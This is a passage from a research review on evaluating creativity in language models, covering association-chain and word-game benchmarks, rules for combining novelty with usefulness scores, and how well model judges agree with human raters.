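Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, returned to free association, which needs no answer key. In their test, Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE), a model receives a seed word, such as "rock", and names three words associated with it. Each begins a separate chain of 20 words, counting the seed, in which every new word should relate only to the one before it. They used 110 seeds from 22 areas of meaning, including animals, law and emotions.

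The score measures how far each word has moved from all the earlier ones. If D(i, j) is the semantic distance between the words at positions i and j, the word at position i scores:

A(i) = [D(i, 1) + D(i, 2) + … + D(i, i − 1)] / (i − 1)

The score for a chain of n words is the average of these values:

chain score = [A(2) + A(3) + … + A(n)] / (n − 1)

An example with invented distances is the chain "rock", "stone", "pebble", "beach". "Stone" is 0.3 from "rock", so A(2) is 0.3. "Pebble" is 0.5 from "rock" and 0.3 from "stone", so A(3) is 0.4. "Beach" is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 from the three earlier words, so A(4) is 0.7. The chain scores (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3, or about 0.47. A plain average of the six distances, as in the Divergent Association Task, would give 0.53. The PACE formula gives more weight to early steps. In a 20-word chain, the distance between the first two words counts 19 times as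 much as the distance between the last word and any one of the others.

Qiu and Hu average the scores of the three chains for each seed, then average over the seeds. The prompt never asks for distant words, so the score reflects how far a model drifts by default. The prompt does ask for a reason for every link, but the formula doesn't use them, so a model that broke the rules by jumping to an unrelated word would usually gain points.

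One study compared leading models of early 2025 with people who had done a similar task in an earlier study. The models did about as well as a general sample of American adults, and professional actors did better than both. People also made more links that did not depend on meaning, such as between words that sound similar. A rhyme can join two words that are far apart in meaning, so some of the longer distances in human chains may reflect wordplay.

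Across 30 models, PACE rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.739 with the creative-writing rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, and 0.660 with the site's overall rankings. Qiu and Hu interpret the gap as a sign that PACE captures creative ability better than it captures general performance. The evidence for this is thin because, with 30 models, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87. The results also depend on the choice of embeddings, and with GloVe the two correlations fell to 0.529 and 0.488.

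*CREATE*, the paper on chains of facts, also tests whether the links in a chain are true. It asks models for many different routes between two named things, such as the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In one answer, GPT-5 gave 19 routes, 13 through his university and six through the Presidential Medal of Freedom. When the scoring ignored factual accuracy, GPT-5 scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but more of GPT-5's links were true. Open models lost much of their score when every link had to be correct. PACE has no comparable check, so it cannot show whether a model reached distant words through sensible links.

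### Training on a word-association game

If associative skill contributes to creativity, practising it might improve other creative work. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde et al., 2026) tested this by training three small open models on a simplified form of the game Codenames. One player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue, which another player uses to guess them. For example, "platform" could be the clue for "chair", "altar" and "stage".

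The models practised both roles. When a model gave a clue, a separate Gemini model did the guessing, and the reward depended on the result:

reward = share of targets guessed − share of non-targets guessed − share of guesses not on the board

Suppose a board has four targets and three other words, and the guesser picks three targets and one of the others. The reward is 3/4 − 1/3, or about 0.42. An unusual clue earns nothing extra, so the reward is for fit, as in the Remote Associates Test. Most boards also drew all their targets from a single topic, so a close association could be enough. For the targets "tide", "wave" and "salt", for example, the clue "ocean" would work.

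The largest model, Qwen3-8B, improved on 20 of 23 creativity measures. These covered short and long stories, interpreting metaphors, explaining and matching cartoon captions, and solving practical problems with limited tools. The words in its lists of unrelated words became slightly more distant in meaning and more varied. Most gains were small. Ratings of creativity in short stories rose from 2.67 to 2.86, and accuracy on remote associates rose from 34.3 to 35.1 per cent. If the test had 271 items, which would fit these percentages, the model solved two more than before.

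If each of the 23 measures were equally likely to rise or fall, 20 or more would rise about once in 4,000 trials. But the measures overlap and all come from one trained copy of the model, so the real probability of getting this result by chance is higher. Deshpande and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a game without word associations. They acknowledge that reward training in general, or the written reasoning that went with it, may explain part of the effect.

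On creativity tasks, the two smaller models improved at captions and practical problems, but the variety of words in their lists of unrelated nouns fell by a third in one and by half in the other. They mostly improved at mathematics and science, while the 8B model got slightly worse at these overall.

The 8B model's ratings for creative alternative uses also fell slightly. Its clearest loss was on the *New York Times* puzzle Connections, which has the same format as the *Only Connect* wall and is one of the tasks most like Codenames. After training, it fully solved 47.2 per cent of the puzzles, down from 50.8 per cent. The trained model wrote longer reasoning and more often broke the rule that each word belongs to one group. With written reasoning turned off, it solved 27.3 per cent both before and after training.

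## Ways to combine novelty with usefulness

Evaluators who score outputs for both novelty and usefulness often want a single number to rank the outputs or the models that produced them. How they combine the two scores can change which output ranks first.

### One example under every rule

Suppose three outputs have scores between 0 and 1. Output A has a novelty of 0.9 and a usefulness of 0.2, so it is a strange idea that barely works. Output C is a sound idea with little new in it, at 0.4 and 0.8. Output B is in between, at 0.6 and 0.5. With n for novelty and u for usefulness, the main rules are:

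- **Gate:** discard every output whose usefulness is below a threshold, then rank the rest by n.
- **Arithmetic mean:** (n + u) / 2
- **Product:** n × u
- **Harmonic mean:** 2nu / (n + u)
- **Pareto front:** keep every output that no other output matches or beats on both qualities, and give no overall score.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
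| Gate at 0.3 | Discarded | 0.60 | 0.40 | B |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | C |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.32 | C |
| Harmonic mean | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.53 | B |
| Pareto front | On the front | On the front | On the front | None |

### What each rule assumes

Under a gate, usefulness matters only up to the threshold, so the result depends largely on where the threshold is set. A would win at 0.1, and C would win at 0.6. Nakajima and colleagues' conditional word test uses such a gate, with a threshold based on random nouns.

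The arithmetic mean lets more of one quality make up for less of the other at a fixed rate, however little of either remains. An output with perfect novelty and no usefulness scores 0.5. This conflicts with the usual reading of the standard definition of creativity, which requires both qualities. *Disentangling Novelty and Usefulness* calls each of them "necessary conditions" for creativity. The product and the harmonic mean are consistent with that reading because both fall to zero when either quality does.

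The product and harmonic mean also give more weight to whichever quality is lower. A 0.01 rise in A's usefulness offsets a fall in its novelty of 0.01 under the mean, about 0.04 under the product, and about 0.16 under the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean penalizes imbalance the most, so B scores higher than C on it despite having a smaller product.

B never has the highest weighted arithmetic mean, whatever the weights, because it lies below the straight line from A to C on a graph of the two scores. C scores highest when novelty carries less than about 55 per cent of the weight, and A scores highest above that. Some outputs on the Pareto front therefore never rank first by weighted average, even though no other output beats them on both qualities.

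The winner also depends on how strictly the judge scores usefulness. Suppose a stricter judge halves every usefulness score. A now ranks first by the mean, while C ranks first by the harmonic mean and the gate at 0.3. C still ranks first by the product, because halving every usefulness score halves every product and leaves the order unchanged. All three outputs remain on the Pareto front.

Multiplying novelty by usefulness also has a weakness: it can favor useless answers when the rating scale does not start at zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, a useless but very novel answer scores 5 × 1 = 5, while a slightly novel, slightly useful one scores 2 × 2 = 4. Evaluators who multiply ratings need to rescale them to start at zero first.

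### How people weigh the two

One way to choose a rule is to study how people judge creativity. For *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?*, Diedrich, Benedek and colleagues (2015) had eighteen judges rate ideas that 1,500 people had produced in a verbal and a drawing task. The judges rated the ideas for novelty, usefulness or creativity. Novelty predicted the creativity ratings much better than usefulness did. In *Evaluating Creativity*, Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022) give the standardised coefficients as 0.75 to 0.81 for novelty and 0.26 to 0.32 for usefulness.

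Usefulness clearly affected the creativity ratings of highly novel ideas but made little difference to those of common ones. Diedrich and colleagues conclude that novelty is the first criterion for creativity and usefulness the second.

None of the rules in the table fits this pattern exactly. The product partly fits, because an extra 0.1 of usefulness adds more to the score when novelty is high, but unlike the judges, it treats novelty and usefulness alike. A gate would fit better if it set a threshold on novelty and ranked by usefulness, instead of the reverse. With the threshold at 0.5, that rule would discard C and choose B over A.

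The ideas in that study came from divergent-thinking tasks, where nobody has to live with a bad answer. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of idea. Their participants rated 48 uses for a table or a shoe and ten real proposals for reviving declining cities, scoring each for novelty, usefulness and creativity from 1 to 7. The researchers then fitted a separate regression for each person. The average coefficients were:

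| Ideas rated | Novelty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for a table or shoe | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Urban projects | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Usefulness counted three times as much for the urban projects as for alternative uses, though novelty still counted for more than usefulness. A formula fitted to ratings of alternative uses would therefore undervalue usefulness in practical work. The raters also differed widely, with standard deviations of 0.33 to 0.39 in their coefficients. Some of that spread must be noise, especially for the projects, where each regression used ten ratings.

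The participants received almost no guidance on what "creative" meant, so the coefficients describe how people use the word. They are a good basis for a metric meant to predict human ratings, but a weaker one for a metric meant to apply the standard definition of creativity, which people may not follow when they rate a use for a shoe.

Heinen and Johnson (2018) found that creative answers fell between common and random ones in semantic distance. If so, when a score measures semantic distance but not usefulness, a higher score is a sign of creativity only up to a point.

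### The arithmetic mean in Universe of Thoughts

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, tested prompting methods based on Boden's account of creativity. One of them, the combinational method, has a model borrow a mechanism from a distant field and adapt it to the problem. The tasks were to manage traffic on a one-lane bridge, to reduce peak electricity demand and to strengthen ties between social groups. The scoring has four steps:

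1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reduces each solution to its core idea, so that length and polish count for less.
2. It rates the idea's utility from 0 to 10 against a few standard solutions that the researchers wrote, and the rating is divided by 10.
3. Novelty is one minus the idea's similarity to the closest standard solution, rescaled so that a reference "optimal" solution marks the practical maximum.
4. Creativity = (novelty + utility) / 2.

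The researchers list only three or four standard solutions for each task, so an idea familiar to traffic engineers can count as new if it isn't on the list. The utility rating rewards originality a second time, because its top band is for a "state-of-the-art or paradigm-shifting approach".

The results show that the choice of rule can change which method ranks first. On the social task, the combinational method, using GPT-4o, averaged 0.799 for novelty and 0.500 for utility. GPT-5, given a single plain prompt, averaged 0.652 and 0.610. The arithmetic mean puts the combinational method ahead, 0.649 to 0.631, while the harmonic mean of the same averages puts GPT-5 ahead, 0.630 to 0.615. With only ten solutions per method, neither gap is large enough to show which method is better. Ten PhD students also judged the solutions and rated GPT-5's as more novel.

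Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani score feasibility (whether a solution obeys the task's rules) but leave it out of the creativity score. On the social task, GPT-5 scored 0.870 for feasibility and the combinational method scored 0.530. Requiring a minimum feasibility score could have changed the comparison, because a solution that breaks the rules can still earn full marks for novelty.

The combined score also looks better validated than its parts. Across 27 pairings of method and task, Gemini's creativity scores had a correlation of 0.708 with human scores. The correlation for novelty alone was 0.224, too weak to distinguish from chance. Readers who see only the first figure might trust the novelty scores too much.

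### The harmonic mean of originality and quality

Padmakumar and colleagues use a stricter rule. Their score is the harmonic mean of a text's quality and its originality, which is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the model's training data:

score = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

GPT-4o rates the quality of each story ending, line of poetry or practical solution from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings, with coefficients from 0.53 to 0.62.

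These methods compute a score for each output and then average the scores. The order matters for any rule except the arithmetic mean. If half of a model's outputs are excellent copies (quality 1, originality 0) and half are original gibberish (quality 0, originality 1), its average quality and average originality are both 0.5, and the harmonic mean of those averages is 0.5. Taking the harmonic mean of each output first gives 0 every time, so the average is also 0.

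An experiment with sampling temperature makes the best case for a combined score. Padmakumar and colleagues raised the temperature of the open model OLMo-7B from 0.5 to 2. The share of unseen n-grams kept rising, so an evaluator who measured only originality would have recommended the highest setting. The combined score rose at first and then fell, because the text eventually became too poor for its originality to compensate.

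A combined score can barely change even when novelty rises and quality falls. In one experiment with poetry, researchers listed the literary devices in a model's line, forbade the model to use them again and repeated the process. The share of unseen 6-grams rose from 0.866 to 0.899, while quality fell from 0.617 to 0.591. The combined score rose by only 0.008, so a reader who saw only that score could conclude that the method had almost no effect.

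### Rewarding only new answers in NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (2025) scores sets of answers. A model answers the same prompt ten times, and a trained classifier groups answers that are effectively the same. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes the benchmark's two scores. The first is the number of distinct groups. The second, cumulative utility, adds up the quality of the first answer in each group. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test a training method, likewise gives repeated answers a utility of zero.

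With k answers, the formula is:

cumulative utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × (r₁u₁ + p r₂u₂ + p² r₃u₃ + … )

Here u is the quality of an answer from 1 to 10, and r is 1 for a new answer and 0 for a repeat. The patience factor p, set at 0.8, makes later answers count for less because a user may stop reading before reaching them. The fraction in front keeps the total on the same scale as u.

This score first filters answers for novelty and then sums the quality of those that pass, the reverse of the order in the conditional word test. It compares each answer with the model's own earlier answers, so it measures what this report calls diversity, despite the benchmark's name.

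If a model gives the same answer ten times and that answer is worth 8, its cumulative utility is about 1.8. Replacing one of the repeats with a different answer worth 8 raises the total to about 3.2 if the new answer comes second, but only to about 2.0 if it comes last. Ten different answers worth 2 each also score 2.0, so a model with ten poor ideas scores higher than one that repeats a good idea. That may suit brainstorming, but someone who needs one reliable answer would prefer the model that repeats the good idea.

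Older models scored low. Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.04 distinct answers out of ten and a cumulative utility of 2.67, while Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 1.94 and 2.50.

### A gate and a mean in Kombine

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) combines two of the rules. Its benchmark, Kombine, requires associations, analogies and blends between unrelated things. The current version covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

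In the association task, a model links two things through a chain of facts. Claude Opus 5 went from radio to the Milky Way by way of the song "Vincent", the painter Vincent van Gogh and *The Starry Night*. Each chain receives three scores:

- **Utility** is 1 if every link is true and 0 otherwise. Another language model checks the facts.
- **Surprise** is the average semantic distance between neighbouring items in the chain.
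- **Originality** is the average distance between the items and links the model added and the five most similar ones in other answers to the same question.

A chain with a false link gets zero for all three, and the task score is their mean. For a single chain, this amounts to:

score = utility × (1 + surprise + originality) / 3

A true chain therefore scores at least a third even if it is dull, while a false chain scores nothing, however surprising it is. Analogies and blends are scored the same way, but with six scores, because these tasks also require an invented concept. Judges check whether the concept is coherent and whether it draws on the analogy or blend.

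Seventy-five people recruited online did the same tasks and scored 13.7 per cent overall, lower than every model. The top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 55.2 per cent. On associations, people scored 14.0 per cent for surprise, compared with 52.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. This gap does not necessarily mean that human associations are far less surprising.

The average surprise scores include a zero for every failed chain. Only 22.1 per cent of the human chains were valid, compared with 77.4 per cent of Opus's. Dividing average surprise by the share of valid chains gives 0.63 for people and 0.67 for Opus, so their valid chains were about equally surprising. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues also attribute the gap between people and Opus mainly to utility. Part of it may reflect effort, since questions that participants skipped scored zero on every measure.

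### When usefulness stands for general capability

A creativity score that includes usefulness also depends on whatever makes a model useful, including knowledge, careful reasoning and instruction following. A stronger model may therefore rank higher on creativity without being more original.

Padmakumar and colleagues found that, on story endings, moving from OLMo-1B to the larger OLMo-7B raised quality from 0.614 to 0.766, while the share of unseen 5-grams stayed almost the same, at 0.376 and 0.374. The harmonic mean of these averages rises from 0.47 to 0.50, entirely because of the higher quality.

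On poetry, however, the larger model's gain came from originality, while its quality fell slightly. Further training of OLMo-7B on instructions and preferences raised both the originality and quality of its poetry, but the researchers could compare only one pair of models with and without this training.

Kombine is vulnerable to the same problem, because a model that knows more facts can build more true chains. Yet its association scores do not simply follow general capability. GPT-5-mini scored 47.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3 per cent, both ahead of the much newer GPT-6 Astra at 45.6 per cent. The blending scores were in the order capability would predict, with GPT-6 Astra at 56.5 per cent and the two smaller models below 20 per cent.

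Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing every method on the same model. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani ran all their competing methods on GPT-4o and reported GPT-5 only for context, so a stronger underlying model cannot explain the differences among the methods. Comparisons between models need another approach, such as comparing the novelty of models with similar usefulness scores.

A creativity score should still reflect some capability. An engineer who knows more about materials can invent better bridges, and the standard definition of creativity includes usefulness, such as whether the bridge stands up. But a single score does not show whether a model improved because its ideas were newer or because it made fewer mistakes.

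### Keeping novelty separate

Because of this difficulty, *GENIE* does not combine the scores. It treats novelty and quality as independent parts of creativity and measures only novelty. It uses the question-and-answer method described earlier to give each story separate novelty scores for its characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style.

When the researchers rewrote stories one feature at a time, changing the perspective raised the average perspective score from 0.37 to 0.80, and changing the style raised the style score from 0.56 to 0.64. The cosine distance between whole stories rose by 0.05 in both cases, so it detected a change but did not show which feature had changed or that one change was much more unusual than the other.

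Separate scores are also more informative about attempts to make models more creative. Having a model write a detailed outline before the story raised novelty by 0.03 for perspective and 0.02 for style, but did not raise it for plot, setting or social atmosphere. The average gain over all six features would be about 0.01, and a developer who wanted more novel plots could not tell from that figure that outlining had not produced them.

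*GENIE* also tested a model trained to predict which of two stories readers prefer. The model scored the rewritten stories lower than the originals for every feature, so adding its scores to a novelty measure would have cancelled some of the gain. The lower scores are more likely due to clumsier prose than to novelty, because the model also scored plain paraphrases lower, and some of the rewrites were forced, including one narrated by a group of canned goods.

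Six separate scores do not produce a ranking, so an editor who can publish only one story must still decide how to weigh a new setting against a dull plot or weak prose. *GENIE* also applies a quality gate, a coherence filter with a minimum score of 2 that the researchers chose after reading a sample.

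## Human raters and language models as judges

All the rules for combining novelty with usefulness need usefulness scores, which usually come from a judge because few purposes are clear enough for a program to check. Originality often needs a judge too, since a story can have original wording but a familiar plot. Researchers traditionally asked people for these ratings. Many now ask a language model, which is faster and cheaper, but they then need to know whether its ratings match people's.

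### Experts and other raters

The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the Consensual Assessment Technique, a widely used method for human ratings of creativity, in 1982. Several people with experience in a field, such as poets for poems, rate the same works independently. They get no definition of creativity, so they use their own and compare the works with each other. The researcher then checks how far the ratings agree and averages them.

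If experts rank the works similarly without conferring, the ranking probably reflects more than one person's taste, although experts with similar training may favour the same fashions. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) calls the technique reliable but labour-intensive.

Non-experts are easier to find than expert raters, but their ratings can differ from experts'. In 2008, James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues had ten experts and 106 non-experts rate 205 poems. The non-experts agreed poorly with one another, and their ratings did not match the experts'. Averaging many non-expert ratings reduces random disagreement, but it can't make up for knowledge the raters lack, such as which images poets have already overused.

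### From word distances to trained scorers

Rating thousands of short answers by hand is slow and tiring, so psychologists began to automate it. SemDis, an online tool that Roger Beaty and Dan Johnson described in 2021, measures the semantic distance between an object and its proposed use. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using a shovel to fling tennis balls for a dog, which has a semantic distance of 0.63 from "shovel". These distances predict human originality ratings better for a person's answers as a whole than for single answers.

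In 2023, Peter Organisciak and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 27,217 alternative uses and their human ratings. The resulting scorer, OCSAI, predicts how a person would rate a use. Its scores have correlated with human ratings at up to 0.81, compared with 0.20 for semantic distance. A later scorer, CLAUS, was trained on 136,621 rated answers in 12 languages.

A scoring model trained on human ratings can detect qualities that semantic distance misses, such as cleverness, but it can also learn to score responses on features that only correlate with high ratings, such as length.

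### The elaboration effect

Researchers had mostly checked these scorers on people's answers, which are usually shorter than a model's. Domanti and colleagues tested them on the 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork, all in Italian, from their earlier comparison of ChatGPT-4o with psychology students. The students had given 1,265 answers and ChatGPT-4o the other 3,548. Two trained raters had scored every answer for originality from 1 to 5 without knowing its source. OCSAI, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o then scored the same answers.

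Next, the researchers cut each answer to its core idea and ran the automatic scorers again. They borrowed this method from Vikram Arora and colleagues, who had reduced a description of a shoe filled with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake to "Portable Zen Garden". For each judge, the researchers also split the students at the median of that judge's scores. The average originality scores were:

| Judge | Text judged | ChatGPT-4o's answers | More creative students | Less creative students |
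|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Full answer | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| OCSAI | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Full answer | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |

The human raters placed ChatGPT-4o's full answers between those of the more and less creative students, while all three automatic scorers rated them highest. When the automatic scorers were given only the core ideas, they rated the more creative students highest, though OCSAI's margin fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). Domanti and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference for machine-written answers reversed once they controlled for elaboration.

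The reversal depends partly on how the students were split. Selecting the top half by a judge's scores and then comparing it with ChatGPT-4o on those same scores favours the students. Averaging the two halves is fairer. On core ideas, the students then lead clearly when ChatGPT-4o is the judge (2.41 to 2.06), tie under CLAUS and still trail under OCSAI (2.63 to 2.77). Removing elaboration reduced ChatGPT-4o's advantage under all three scorers but reversed it under only one.

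People did not rate the core ideas, so the study cannot show whether human raters also reward detail. Cutting the detail may have removed some originality, since the toothpick rake is arguably part of what makes the Zen garden inventive. The human ratings are also a coarse standard, because 94 per cent of them were exactly 2.

### Two hundred stories and one model judge

A judge has much more to assess in a story than in a suggested use for a fork. Tutone and colleagues collected 100 short stories that Reddit users had written from prompts. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words from other prompts on the same forum.

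The readers were 115 volunteers, ranging from professors to people outside universities. They gave 441 evaluations, or about 2.2 per story, rating 11 qualities from 1 to 5. The model judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the same qualities. It judged each quality in a fresh session, so that a high mark for fluency, say, would not influence its mark for originality. Neither the readers nor the model knew who had written a story. The average ratings were:

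| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: model stories | Model judge: human stories | Model judge: model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
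| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers found the two sets similar in creativity. They significantly preferred the models' stories on authenticity and elaboration, and had no other significant preferences. The model judge rated the models' stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. It gave every model story a 5 for creativity and for five other qualities, so its scores on those six could not distinguish a good model story from a poor one.

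However, the creativity scores alone are weak evidence of bias. The average gap between the two sets was 0.10 points for the judge and 0.11 for the readers. The judge's gap was statistically significant because its scores hardly varied. The bias is clearer on novelty, where the gap was 0.70 points for the judge and 0.15 for the readers.

 

Llama wrote none of the stories, so the bias that Tutone and colleagues call self-preference is better described as a preference for model-written text in general.

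The judge did little better at ranking the human stories. Tutone and colleagues measured its agreement with readers using Kendall's correlation, which usually comes out lower than Spearman's. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity, 0.01 for surprise and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest. The judge's creativity ratings followed its own elaboration ratings most closely and had no relation to its surprise ratings, while readers' creativity ratings were more closely tied to novelty, originality and surprise. Lu, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between a model judge's scores and human reviewers'.

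The automatic metrics barely correlated with the readers' ratings. The Creativity Index had a Spearman correlation of 0.07 with creativity and no more than 0.11 with any quality. Perplexity had a correlation of −0.23 with effectiveness, so readers tended to rate more predictable text as slightly more effective. The highest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive syntax and elaboration.

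With about two ratings per story, the human averages are noisy, which lowers every correlation with them. If two readers' ratings of the same story correlate at 0.2, even a metric that perfectly predicted the average opinion of a huge crowd would correlate at only about 0.6 with these averages. In that case, correcting for the noise would raise the Creativity Index's correlation from 0.07 to about 0.12, which is still very weak.

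Translation may also have blurred the comparison. Readers could choose English or Italian, and 91 per cent were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian read a model's phrasing.

Creative-writing experts found a larger gap in a 2024 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, which *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge* summarises. They applied 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories, and the models' stories passed three to ten times less often than the human ones. But those models were older and the human authors were professionals, so the raters' expertise may not explain the larger gap.

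### Why other studies find better agreement

*Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* (Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, 2025) reported much more favourable results. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote common, creative and highly creative uses for five objects, then judged all 300. Average rank correlations between the judges ranged from 0.77 to 0.87, and no model favoured its own answers.

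This was an easy test. For each object, the researchers averaged the scores of the five uses each model wrote at each level, which left 12 averages to rank. Two judges who ranked the three levels correctly but ordered the four models within each level at random would still have an average rank correlation of about 0.90. The reported agreement therefore shows that the judges could tell routine uses from unusual ones, but not that they could rank two unusual ones.

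The study also checked accuracy against the level specified in each prompt, without human ratings. All the answers came from models, so the study could not detect a preference for machine-written over human text. The prompts specified five-word answers, which left little room for elaboration to affect the scores.

Comparisons of language model judges with human raters on short answers have given mixed results. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Qwen3.6-27B's ratings of 139 uses correlated at 0.57 to 0.64 with the average of two human raters, whose own ratings correlated at 0.67 to 0.84 with each other. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) cites an earlier study in which agreement on alternative uses was 0.49 between model and people and 0.39 among people. It also cites a second study that found a correlation of 0.31 on a complex task with several steps, though the two studies used different coefficients.

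Instructions may matter as much as length. Tutone and colleagues' readers used a scale from poor to excellent, but the instructions for the model judge, Llama, defined 5 as clear, strong evidence of the quality. By that definition, a story with one obvious twist could earn a 5 for surprise. Llama was also given one story at a time, while Al Rabeyah and colleagues' judges were given 12 or 60 uses together and could compare them. Either difference could have contributed to the ceiling effect, in which most scores bunch at the maximum.

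Agreement with human raters also depends on which model is the judge. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings closely matched people's, while GPT-4o tended to score model texts above human ones. *InsightPro* (2026) compared model judges with three experts on 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.59, about as well as the experts' ratings correlated with each other (0.57), while the smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.43.

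A much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), had less encouraging results. It compared models' ratings of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings, and no model's correlation with the experts exceeded 0.35 on any quality. Many of the models' ratings clustered around mediocre, which, like a ceiling effect, leaves too little variation to rank the ideas.

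### When a model may replace a rater

No single correlation marks the point at which a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore proposed a pass-or-fail test that needs at least three human raters and about 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, check whether the model's rating or the absent rater's is closer to the remaining raters' scores. If the absent rater gave a story 5, the others gave it 3 and 4, and the model gave it 4, the model wins that story.
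3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because human ratings cost more. The researchers used 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model beats this rater if its figure is significantly higher than the result.
5. Repeat for every rater. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

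At least one model passed the test on nine of ten datasets, none of which was a creativity test. *CreativityPrism* later applied the same test to creativity judges. It removed story-writing and "just suppose" questions after annotators found them too subjective to judge. Removing them makes the remaining scores more trustworthy but excludes work for which good judgment may matter most.

The test can favor a judge that cannot rank the answers. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, the ideal judge predicts the raters' mean. Suppose the raters are equally strict but their scores correlate at less than 0.5. A judge that gave every answer the overall average score would then typically come closer than a human rater on more than half the answers.

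*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea for studies in which different people rate different items. The procedure repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's and measures the change in disagreement. By default, a model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10 per cent. Models passed in 35 per cent of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 47 per cent with the best prompt for each.

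Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human raters' agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale that corrects for chance. The test also needs three human ratings per item, but Tutone and colleagues' readers gave the average story fewer than three.

### Correcting for strict and lenient judges

Judge Response Theory, which Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme proposed in 2019, treats a rating as evidence about both the work and the judge. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, applied it to model judges. The probability that a judge rates an output above a given point on the scale is:

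P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the output's estimated creativity, and b is the judge's threshold for that point, so a severe judge has high thresholds. The judge's discrimination, a, is how sharply its ratings respond to differences in creativity.

Suppose an output has a θ of 1. A judge with a discrimination of 2 and a threshold of 0.5 for awarding at least a 4 would do so 73 per cent of the time. A more lenient judge, with the same discrimination but a threshold of −0.5, would do so 95 per cent of the time. The method allows for this difference, so a 4 from the lenient judge raises the output's estimated θ less. If the first judge's discrimination were only 0.5, it would award at least a 4 to this output 56 per cent of the time and to a weaker one (θ = 0) 44 per cent of the time. The method would therefore give its ratings less weight.

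Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues had two of three model judges rate each of 92,080 outputs. GPT-4.1-mini was the most lenient and Gemini 3 Flash the most severe. Rank correlations between judges ranged from 0.30 for witty everyday observations to 0.88 for one creative-writing benchmark. Correcting for severity and discrimination changed the overall ranking of models only slightly.

The correction works by comparing judges, so it cannot remove a bias they share. If all three judges favour detailed, polished prose, the method counts that preference as creativity.

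The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on 48,299 of the calibrated ratings to make AGC-Judge. On three benchmarks not used in its training, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from frontier model judges. This correlation measures agreement with other models rather than with people. The training data contained no human answers or ratings.

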